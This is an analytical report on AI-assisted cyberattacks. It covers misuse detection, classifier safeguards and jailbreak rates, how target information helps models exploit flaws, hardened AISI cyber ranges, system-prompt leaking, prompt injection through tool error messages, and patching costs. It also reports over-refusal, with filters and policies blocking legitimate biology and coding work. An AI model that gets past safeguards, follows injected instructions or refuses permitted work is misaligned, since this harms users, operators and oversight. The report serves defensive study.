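A user's history helps, especially if the model reading it is large enough to detect a pattern. Llama 3 70B scored only 0.71 without the history. But even the best detector here would be hard to use. Suppose that 100 of a million users are attackers. A detector that catches 21% of attackers and flags 1% of everyone else would flag 21 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. The provider couldn't reasonably ban them all and would need another way to narrow the list. All the detectors also flagged more innocent users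 when harmful requests were only a small part of what a user asked.

Real monitoring may do better than this, because the detectors were small, older open-weight models with an unusually hard task. The harmless questions covered the same dangerous subjects as the harmful ones, whereas most of a provider's customers don't ask about those subjects at all. Companies can also use payment records.

### What classifiers have achieved

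The results for classifiers are much more encouraging, at least for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's first system, published in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Both were trained on artificial examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks worked without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. With the classifiers, the model refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and was 23.7% more expensive to run.

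A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a better version that uses far less compute. It evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. A first check, which takes very little compute, reads signals inside the main model while that model writes its answer. Only the traffic this check flags as suspicious, about 5.5%, goes to a classifier that needs more compute.

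Anthropic paid testers to attack this system and three others by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious failure is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious failures | Real requests flagged |
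|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks of requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Answers judged together with requests | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same with a cheaper classifier as a first check | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the check inside the model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final version. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that works on all eight questions.

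The newer design clearly needs less extra computing. Anthropic now puts the figure at roughly 1%, according to *Exstill*. The improvement in security is less certain because there are so few failures to compare. At the older design's failure rate, testers would expect three or four failures in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Specialists working outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

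Cunningham and colleagues compare their false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design flagged only 0.073% in their own tests. It is fairer to say that false refusals were already rare and stayed rare. Even so, most flags probably concern innocent people. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a classifier flags five in 10,000, at least four of those five flags are wrong.

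Jailbreaks that get past a filter may also make the model's help noticeably worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a science test while using two kinds of jailbreak that worked against the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that another jailbreak might reduce performance less.

### Filters for cyberattacks

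An equally good filter for cyberattacks is harder to build, because far more harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The 0.05% is therefore a poor guide to how often a cyber filter would block programmers' harmless requests.

SC Media reported that Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same two-stage design. Based on internal and external tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking them as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". After the June order, CAISI tested the old and new versions and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

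Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests of hacking ability because flagged requests go to that model. This keeps the newest abilities from the public, but the public can still use a model with considerable hacking ability. Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, had already solved all of RAND's challenges. Opus 4.8 may refuse some requests itself, so an attacker won't necessarily have access to its full abilities.

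In a September 2026 test, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*) sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts, using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model gave such an answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

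A good closed model can refuse nearly all openly harmful requests, even when someone disguises them. But Oathout and colleagues tested only single prompts, so they didn't measure attacks split across several prompts. Their results also show where an attacker would go after being refused, as they point out. Their employer, Scale AI, sells this kind of testing.

A low rate of harmful answers also proves little unless the model still answers harmless questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines the rates of both kinds of answer, since otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. It tests closed models through their providers' services and open-weight models without any classifiers, because that is how a motivated attacker would use them.

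*BioFirewall* (2026) gave Claude models biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless, and measured how often they refused to work with them. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of the toxins (83% and 76%), but Sonnet 5 also refused 38% of the harmless sequences, compared with 7% for Opus 4.8. Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences.

Fable 5's filters were strict at first. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that with them on, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions dropped from 93% to 56%, which put it in 94th place. A drop that large suggests that the testers counted blocked questions as wrong, since Opus 4.8 could have answered many of them. When Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%, though professional research in fields such as virology stayed blocked.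 So there were that many false refusals at first partly because Anthropic released the model before the filter was ready.

### Measuring the effort a safeguard adds

Since determined testers can beat most safeguards eventually, it makes sense to ask how much work they add. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds a calculation around this idea. Its example is a novice who tries to make a dangerous pathogen. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

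*P = ∫ f(t) p(t) dt*

where *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest and *p(t)* is the chance of success after *t* hours of work. The model's uplift is *P* with the guarded model minus *P* without any AI. Safeguards reduce *p(t)* because the attacker spends part of the time getting the model to answer.

Suppose an attacker has 40 hours and needs 60 answers that the model would normally refuse. If each answer takes six extra minutes of retrying, the safeguards use up 6 of the 40 hours, and the attack is only a little less likely to succeed. If each answer takes an extra hour, the delays add up to 60 hours, more than the attacker has, and the attacker might do better without the model. The refusals in RAND's trial were probably closer to the first case, and the best classifiers may come closer to the second.

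Once one person finds a jailbreak that works on many requests, others can use it too. If it takes 30 hours to find and 100 people share it, the work averages 18 minutes per person. How quickly the provider blocks a new jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how long it took to find.

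## How much attackers gain from information about the target

A model that doesn't refuse to help with an attack still has to find a weakness in the target, and its chances depend partly on what the attacker can tell it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 real flaws in open-source programs. The typical program has 387,491 lines of code in 1,117 files, and the typical fix changes seven lines in one file. Without information about the flaw, a model has to search the whole program for those lines. Every wrong guess uses up time, money and some of the limited amount of text the model can process at once. A short description that names the function and the kind of mistake removes most of the search, so the model only has to work out how to trigger the flaw.

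### Facts about the target and help from the framework

An attacker can give any model facts about the target, such as source code or passwords. The defender can sometimes keep these facts secret but cannot control the tools and memory that an agent framework supplies.

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two frameworks with the same information. The model had to find a flaw in a program and write an input that made the program crash. It succeeded in 18.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 9.3% in OpenHands, an open-source framework. OpenHands filled the model's working memory much faster because it read entire files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant passages.

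A framework can also use a failed attempt to inform the next one. When Opus 4.5 failed a task, the researchers had it try again with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong. This raised its overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. A real attacker gets less helpful feedback, but still learns something from how the target responds.

### Tests that vary the information

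The best-known result comes from Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 flaws that were already public. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their official descriptions and one (7%) without the descriptions. Although the sample is tiny, the difference is far too large to be luck.

CyberGym tests models with four levels of information about the target. At level 0, the model gets only the source code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 a crash report with function names and line numbers, and level 3 the patch and the repaired code. GPT-4.1 triggered the flaw in 3.5% of tasks at level 0, about 9.4% at level 1, and a higher share at levels 2 and 3.

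CyberGym's scoring exaggerates the value of a description, because a model at level 0 gets credit only for the intended flaw, even though an attacker could use any other. The scores are also noisy. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks, so a model may get credit for one flaw after triggering another.

Newer models score much higher, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, but a single score can't show how much the description helped a model. Evaluators may have little reason to run the other levels. For example, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used only level 1, on the grounds that it is the most realistic and levels 2 and 3 give away part of the solution.

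In *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), agents attack 40 web applications with critical flaws. Given five attempts, agents based on GPT-4o succeeded against up to 13% of the applications without a description of the flaw and up to 25% with one. The size of this gap is uncertain, because *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 10% and 12.5% for the same experiment.

One agent, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions. The described flaw was sometimes harder to exploit than another flaw the agent could find by itself. In a payroll program, for instance, the described flaw was on a page deep inside the application, but AutoGPT got in through the login form.

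### Whether better models need less information

On CVE-Bench, the newest models do almost as well without a description of the flaw as they could with one. *CyberEvolver* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in early 2026 without descriptions or source code, and Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter, reports 93.1% for GPT-5.5. A description could raise the second score by at most seven points. But OpenAI, which ran these tests on 34 of the 40 applications, says its own experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. The flaws also became public in May and June 2024, so the descriptions may have been in newer models' training data.

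*CyberGym-E2E* tested older and newer models on harder tasks, in two settings. In one, the model gets an input that crashes the program, along with the crash report, and has to fix the flaw. In the other, it gets only the code and has to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 82% of tasks with the crash information and 19% without it. GPT-5.4, a newer model, succeeded in 87% and 66%, on a somewhat larger set of tasks.

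These tests measure repair, so they show only indirectly how much information helps an attacker. But triggering a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it, and models improved just as fast at that. Given only the code, Opus 4.5 caused a crash in 25% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 68%.

Attackers can partly make up for missing information by spending more. Shi and colleagues limited each attempt to $10, and more than half of Opus 4.5's attempts ran into the limit. When they removed the limit for Opus 4.6, its success rate from the code alone rose from 38% to 63%, while its success rate with the crash information hardly changed (84% and 86%). A state group that wants to get into one ministry can afford a long search, but a criminal who attacks thousands of small targets can't afford one for each.

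Information still makes a big difference on more realistic targets. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks. For the web applications, the model first got only the site's address, then also a list of the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each. For the networks, it first got only the entry point, then also a map and details such as known flaws or the location of leaked passwords.

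| Test | Model | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 published flaws | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |
| CyberGym, levels 0 and 1 | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| CVE-Bench | GPT-4o | 13% | 25% |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19% | 82% |
| CyberGym-E2E | GPT-5.4 | 66% | 87% |
| AgentCyberRange, web applications | GPT-5.5 | 16% | 33% |
| AgentCyberRange, internal networks | GPT-5.5 | 32% | 46% |

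When the agents missed a flaw in the web applications, it was usually because they never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the start page but only 11% of those six steps away.

In the same study, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro exploited 8% of the web flaws without hints, half as many as GPT-5.5. Giving GPT-5.5 the hints therefore helped roughly as much as switching from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5. The choice of model mattered more inside the networks, where DeepSeek managed 12% and GPT-5.5 managed 32%. The two models ran in different frameworks, which may explain part of the difference. The hints also revealed more than even a careless company is likely to publish, so keeping ordinary documents private would help a defender less than withholding the hints did.

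Access to a target's source code may now help an attacker less than a model one generation newer. XBOW (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, found that GPT-5.5 without source code did better than GPT-5 with it, though the models were only about eight months apart. XBOW also reported that in its tests on known flaws, GPT-5 missed 40% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. So within about eight months, better models had outweighed the protection a defender got in 2025 from keeping code secret, although an attacker with GPT-5.5 would still have done better with the code than without it.

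Some attacks are beyond a model however much it knows about the target. When Anthropic gave its models the known Chrome flaws from ExploitBench, all of them could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress toward turning a crash into control of the browser.

### Booz Allen's test of 18 models

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) compares nine American and nine Chinese models. Booz Allen is a consulting firm and major US government contractor, and it could benefit from the additional spending the report recommends. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm published the report alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks.

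In the first part of the test, the models had to find flaws in two compiled programs, the form that computers run, without seeing the source code. According to Booz Allen, models of every kind scored close to the maximum on a small program with a planted flaw. The other was a large software library with a real, unpublished flaw, and all nine of the leading models that the firm accessed through their providers' services scored zero on it. One of them examined the right component and decided it was safe.

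The report contradicts itself about the genuine flaw. Right after giving the nine zeros, it says that Anthropic's leading models spotted the flaw and that Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zeros refer to the scoring and not to every attempt. The near-perfect results on the planted flaw, which was half of the test, are also hard to reconcile with the overall scores for finding flaws, which are zero for eight of the 18 models. One can safely conclude only that nearly all the models missed the genuine flaw.

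It was also only one flaw, and the two programs differed greatly in size. Giving a model a small program narrows its search, much as a description does. In 2025, Wang and colleagues had two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, search the source code of 431 open-source projects and confirmed 25 flaws that nobody had reported. Those flaws may have been easier to find than Booz Allen's, but the contrast suggests that source code still helps models find subtle flaws in large programs.

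The second part of the test took place on a company network with active defenses. Mythos took full control in every attempt that started with a stolen employee password, and it also succeeded without one. Three other models (Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2) took full control at least once with a password, but every model except Mythos failed without one. For those three, the password seems to have turned a partial break-in into a complete one.

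Booz Allen gave the models no framework in these tests. It then connected a Claude Sonnet model to a framework built for attacks, and reports that the combination rivaled Mythos. The Next Web identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th with 13 points to Mythos's 80. Booz Allen gives no score for the combination, so it isn't clear how close it came to Mythos. If the result holds, an attacker without access to Mythos could make up much of the difference with software, which weakens the case for restricting access. Defenders also couldn't count on a weak model lacking information about their network, because a good framework helps it gather and store that information during an attack.

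### What a defender can keep from attackers

Passwords and digital keys are the most useful things to protect, because an attacker who has them doesn't need to find a flaw. The owner can replace them if they're stolen, but until then, passwords copied in a break-in remain useful to anyone who buys them. Keys written into source code are just as dangerous, because anyone who gets the code also gets the keys, and deleting them from the latest version doesn't remove them from older copies.

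Internal documents often contain passwords too. In one of Liu and colleagues' networks, the company wiki contained the login for the source code server, where an attacker could find the next flaw. The agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. Agents with a better model or framework might avoid that mistake.

Detailed error messages help attackers for the same reason that CyberGym's level 2 crash reports do, which is that they can name the faulty function and its location. A website can record these details privately and show visitors a general message. However, CyberGym tested full crash reports, and most public error messages contain much less detail.

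Companies increasingly build applications by writing hidden instructions for language models, and these instructions are very hard to keep secret. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried to extract the instructions from 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. They succeeded with 81% to 93.5% of the applications, depending on the platform. About half of the applications that leaked their instructions had been explicitly instructed not to.

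Most of what leaked wouldn't help anyone break into a network. About 5% of the leaked instructions described the application's tools and workflows, and 1.6%, or roughly 17 applications, contained keys or other credentials. The instructions for a popular travel planner, for example, included the key to a paid map service.

Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random code in the instructions of each of 363 models, told the model to protect it, and had an AI agent with a human supervisor try to extract it. The agent succeeded with 296 models. A model counted as leaking the code if one attempt succeeded, however many had failed. The sample also included many cheap and obscure models.

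The best models now do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate at resisting users who try to override a developer's instructions. But if each attempt had an independent 0.01% chance of working, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can avoid the problem by storing keys outside the model, in ordinary software that checks what each user may do. The security organization OWASP, quoted by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, advises that the instructions "should not be considered a secret".

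Nobody can keep a flaw in widely used software secret once the fix is public. CyberGym's level 3 simulates this situation, and the attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 showed that an open-weight model can exploit such a flaw. Attackers can use the information against a system until its owner installs the fix.

| Information | Can the defender keep it from attackers? |
|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Yes, and the owner can replace any that leak |
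| Network maps and internal documents | Mostly, until someone gets inside |
| Detailed error messages | Mostly |
| Source code of a company's own software | Often, but attackers can study the compiled program if they can get a copy |
| An AI application's instructions | No |
| Published flaws and patches | No |

Defenders can also mislead attackers. Liu and colleagues' agents repeatedly attacked honeypots, which are fake systems that alert the defender when someone interacts with them, and wasted many steps on machines with no weakness. Booz Allen, which sells deception and similar methods, claims they cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web notes that nobody has verified the figure.

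### The objection that secrecy is weak protection

Security specialists have long been wary of relying on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, requires a system to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Secret designs tend to leak, and secrecy can lead a company to leave flaws unfixed because it thinks nobody will find them.

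Recent models strengthen this objection. *Section 3*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model finds unknown flaws in closed-source as well as open-source software. In OpenAI's tests in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 couldn't produce a complete working exploit against well-protected software, even with the source code. By September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An owner who relies on attackers not knowing about a flaw has to expect a model to find it eventually.

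Open code also helps defenders. Wang and colleagues could search those 431 projects and report the flaws only because the code was public. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the newest models fixed more than 80% of flaws when given the details of a crash, so a precise public report now often leads to a quick repair. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models improve. While it lasts, publishing details may do more good than harm if someone turns the fix into an update and people install it.

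But the objection is about hiding how a system works, and Kerckhoffs's principle depends on keeping the key secret. People outside a company can help it find flaws without its administrator's password, so keeping that password secret doesn't hinder defenders.

The benefit of keeping source code private is harder to judge. A company that does so can use a model to search the code for flaws with more information than an outside attacker has. XBOW found that GPT-5.5 did even better when it had the source code, so this advantage remains. But the company loses the help of outside volunteers, and it gains only if it does the search. If a manufacturer keeps the code of an old medical device private and never examines it, attackers may take longer to find the flaws, but the flaws will still be there when a better model comes out.

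## How far hardening stops AI-assisted attacks

Fixing a weakness protects a system against every attacker, including one who has the source code, a good agent framework and the newest model. It's hard to say how much protection this gives in practice, because companies rarely harden a network and then let AI models attack it repeatedly. AISI has done this with simulated networks called cyber ranges. It has built ranges with increasingly strong defenses since April 2026, and by December two models had beaten the strongest one.

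### Adding defenses to a cyber range

The Last Ones, the 32-step range that AISI used in the spring and summer, has no security software and nobody watching the network, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The builders also built in a route for models to find. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended company.

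The newer ranges have controls that a competent security team would use. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists real-time antivirus, signed network traffic and patched machines. The builders also disabled weak logins. In general, these controls work as follows:

| Control | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time antivirus | Known hacking tools, as soon as someone runs them | Tools that the attacker has written or altered |
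| Weak logins disabled | Guessed passwords, and old login methods that accept stolen password data | A valid password or key |
| Signed traffic | Forged or altered messages between machines | Messages from a machine the attacker already controls |
| Patching | Exploits for published flaws | Zero-days and insecure settings |

Models completed fewer attacks on the better-defended ranges, until OpenAI's newest models arrived:

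| Range | Defenses | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Almost none, planted route | Mythos Preview 3 of 10; the two most reliable models by July, 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Stronger | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10; Mythos 5 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, harder version | Stronger | Kimi K3.1 Pro one; Mythos 5 none |
| Zero Energy | Strong, no planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol none; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

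The fairest comparison is between the three newer ranges, where the same two models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, went from five successes to one and then to none. These numbers are small. If each model also had ten attempts on the harder version of Doing Life, a drop from five to one would happen by luck about one time in eleven. Mythos 5 also did no better on Doing Life than its predecessor did on the undefended range, so the defenses may have canceled out a generation of progress. But the networks also differ in other ways, and several controls changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much each control contributed.

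### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and NCSC helped review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning the designers worked out in advance how attackers might get in.

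*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network whose corporate, management and research parts each have their own system of accounts, so an intruder who takes over one part doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary office computers. Employees use a single central login, traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on individual machines. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account. To succeed, it has to get the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part.

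AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the services they were attacking, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do on its earlier ranges. Antivirus software that mainly recognizes known tools is less likely to catch tools that a model has built itself.

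A misconfigured router helped the models, though. It let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outward-facing machines they were supposed to break into first. The result is weak evidence about how well the outer defenses would have held. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that hides login data from intruders on a machine, because it didn't work well in the simulation. And the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

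In other ways, Zero Energy was probably harder to attack than a typical company. It had no forgotten old servers and no employees who might open a malicious attachment. It was also small and used no cloud services, so the result may not apply to companies that run most of their systems in the cloud.

The most important missing defense was a person or an AI system responding to alarms. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting the attack down. An attack that takes 42.6 hours would finish without being stopped about 1% of the time, one that takes 15.4 hours about 20% of the time, and one that takes 5.3 hours about 57% of the time. Monitoring could stop many attacks that get past every other control, but teams would have to respond faster as models get faster. AISI hasn't shown whether the models could avoid detection on a real network.

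Results on real products are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave models goals to achieve against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. So well-built products still resist the best models much of the time, but the improvement from one model to the next was large.

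NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published its results. 凤凰网's *英国监管机构：OpenAI最新GPT-6模型网络攻击能力实现“重大跃升”* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times story, says NCSC considered it possible, even likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the protection it commonly sees. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes NCSC's advice to organizations, which was to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. None of this advice was new, but NCSC wanted organizations to act on it faster. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, NCSC also considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

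AISI switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get this performance. On this network, the best model almost always succeeded, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, failed. In the basic calculation at the start, the gap between their success rates determines how many attacks a restriction prevents. On a neglected network, where both models get in, the gap is close to zero. Safeguards on the strongest models may therefore protect well-defended organizations most, until open-weight models catch up.

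### Applications with a model inside

Websites and internal tools that contain a language model need hardening too. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) examines eight types of web attack that work through such a model. It finds that the flaw is usually in the application around the model, which passes whatever the model writes to a database, a web page or another program without checking it.

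The researchers built a test application and attacked it in five scenarios with seven models, which varied a lot in how easily an attacker could misuse them. Instructions telling the model what not to do worked against direct attacks, in which a user asks for something forbidden, but not reliably against indirect attacks, in which the harmful instruction is in material the model reads during a task. A company that relies on such instructions also has to retest them whenever it changes models.

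Limits in the application and the network apply regardless of what the model outputs. For instance, if a customer-service chatbot looks up orders through a database account that can only read the current customer's records, an attacker who manipulates the model still can't delete the database or copy everyone's data. The application can let the model open only web addresses on a short approved list, and a firewall can keep the chatbot's server away from internal systems. Before showing the model's answer on a page, the application can convert it to plain text so that a browser won't run any code in it.

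Coding agents are harder to limit this way because they need permission to change files and run commands. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work with a component run by another team, such as a test server, after an attacker has taken over that component. The attacker puts harmful instructions in the component's error messages, which the agent has to read to do its work. Without special defenses, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials with five models. Against two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, they succeeded less often, about 60% of the time.

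General warnings to be careful barely helped. Explicit policies that named forbidden operations cut the success rate from 94.7% to 6.0% for one model and from 66.0% to 11.3% for another. But these policies also made the agents refuse a considerable amount of legitimate work, similar to the refusals defenders got in the study by Campbell and colleagues. A developer whose agent keeps refusing to change file permissions may switch the policy off.

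Even a 6% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying, and a hijacked component can send a new message every time the agent contacts it. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the attacker would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At 11.3% per attempt, that chance would be about 70%. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a model that resists a message once may well resist it again, but a policy written into a prompt still shouldn't be the only barrier.

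Fu and colleagues suggest that software outside the model should keep track of where each message came from and check sensitive actions before the agent carries them out. For example, a test server is authorized to report a failed test, but not to have files changed on a developer's computer. If the agent tries to change them because of the server's message, the software could block the action or ask the developer. They didn't build or test such a system, so it is still unknown how much it would interfere with legitimate work.

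### Why fixes fall behind

Patching was one of the controls in AISI's ranges and a main part of NCSC's advice, but it can only keep up if people fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them. In November 2026, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Every fix removes a flaw that an attacker could have found, but this many fixes also create a lot of work for the people who review and install them.

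Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, break this work into steps. A model produces reports of suspected flaws. Someone has to check which ones are real, prepare a fix with tests, and then review and release it. In slightly simplified form, their formula is:

*cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking + preparing + reviewing and releasing) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)*

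Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 1,000 reports for $2 each and that 10% are genuine. Checking each report takes an hour at $100, and preparing, reviewing and releasing each of the 100 fixes takes ten hours at the same rate. The total is $2,000 for the reports, $100,000 for checking them and $100,000 for the fixes, or $2,020 per fix. If the next model produced the reports for free, the cost per fix would fall only to $2,000. If reports still cost $2 but each came with a working demonstration that cut checking to 15 minutes, the cost per fix would fall to $1,270.

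A better model therefore helps defenders most if it reduces the human work after a flaw is found. Large numbers of poor reports add to that work, because someone has to reject them. In the example, if only 2% of the reports were genuine, each fix would cost $6,100. Proof that a flaw matters also helps people decide what to fix first. Of the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity.

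Mozilla could fix that many because it already had systems for testing Firefox automatically, removing duplicate reports, assigning work and shipping updates. Most open-source projects don't have these systems. Pesoli and colleagues expect these projects to have the most trouble, since a volunteer can receive hundreds of AI-generated reports overnight without having any more time to review them.

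Money alone may not solve this quickly, because a newcomer needs time to learn a complicated program well enough to approve changes to it. AI can write many of the fixes too, but a bad fix to an operating system can crash a great many machines, so someone has to decide whether it is safe to release. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that finding and exploiting a flaw is much easier than patching it. An attacker needs only one exploit that works, and can try another if the first crashes the target.

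The owners of systems then have to install the fixes. According to Martin's summary of NCSC's annual report, even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws for which the owner hasn't installed an existing patch in time. The report attributes this to years of neglected maintenance and to companies that keep outdated systems running to save money. Such delays are more dangerous now that models can turn a patch into an exploit.

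Even perfect patching would leave attackers other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which 20% of breaches began with a software flaw, 22% with misused passwords or other login details, and 16% with phishing. In investigations by the security company Mandiant, software flaws accounted for 33%. Substitution also limits hardening. An attacker who meets a fully patched server may buy an employee's password instead, so owners have to close several routes at once.

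### Who can't harden in time

Owners of old equipment that will never get a patch can disconnect it from the internet, put it on its own network and limit access to a few accounts. These measures take days or weeks, while replacing the equipment can take years, and they help against undiscovered flaws.

Small companies with nobody to install patches can turn on automatic updates and hire an outside firm to watch for alarms at night. NCSC's Cyber Essentials program guides organizations through the basics. These measures wouldn't have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, but most criminals don't yet have such a capable model without safeguards, and weaker models get stuck more easily.

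Volunteer maintainers benefit when whoever finds a flaw also sends a test that reproduces it and a fix ready for review. Companies that depend on the software could pay for reviewers as well as searches for flaws. Early access to a strong model helps only projects that can handle the flaws it finds. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the model showed critical hacking abilities in testing, and in the meantime gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Such a delay gives maintainers extra weeks, but a project with two reviewers may need longer to clear its backlog.

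Governments can do some of the defensive work centrally. Britain has budgeted £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks inside organizations. In a pilot on the government's own networks, AI found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The new center could add to the backlog of unfixed flaws if it only reports more problems to system owners. Cyber Shield might help more where owners are slow to fix flaws, because blocking an attack doesn't require fixing the flaw first.

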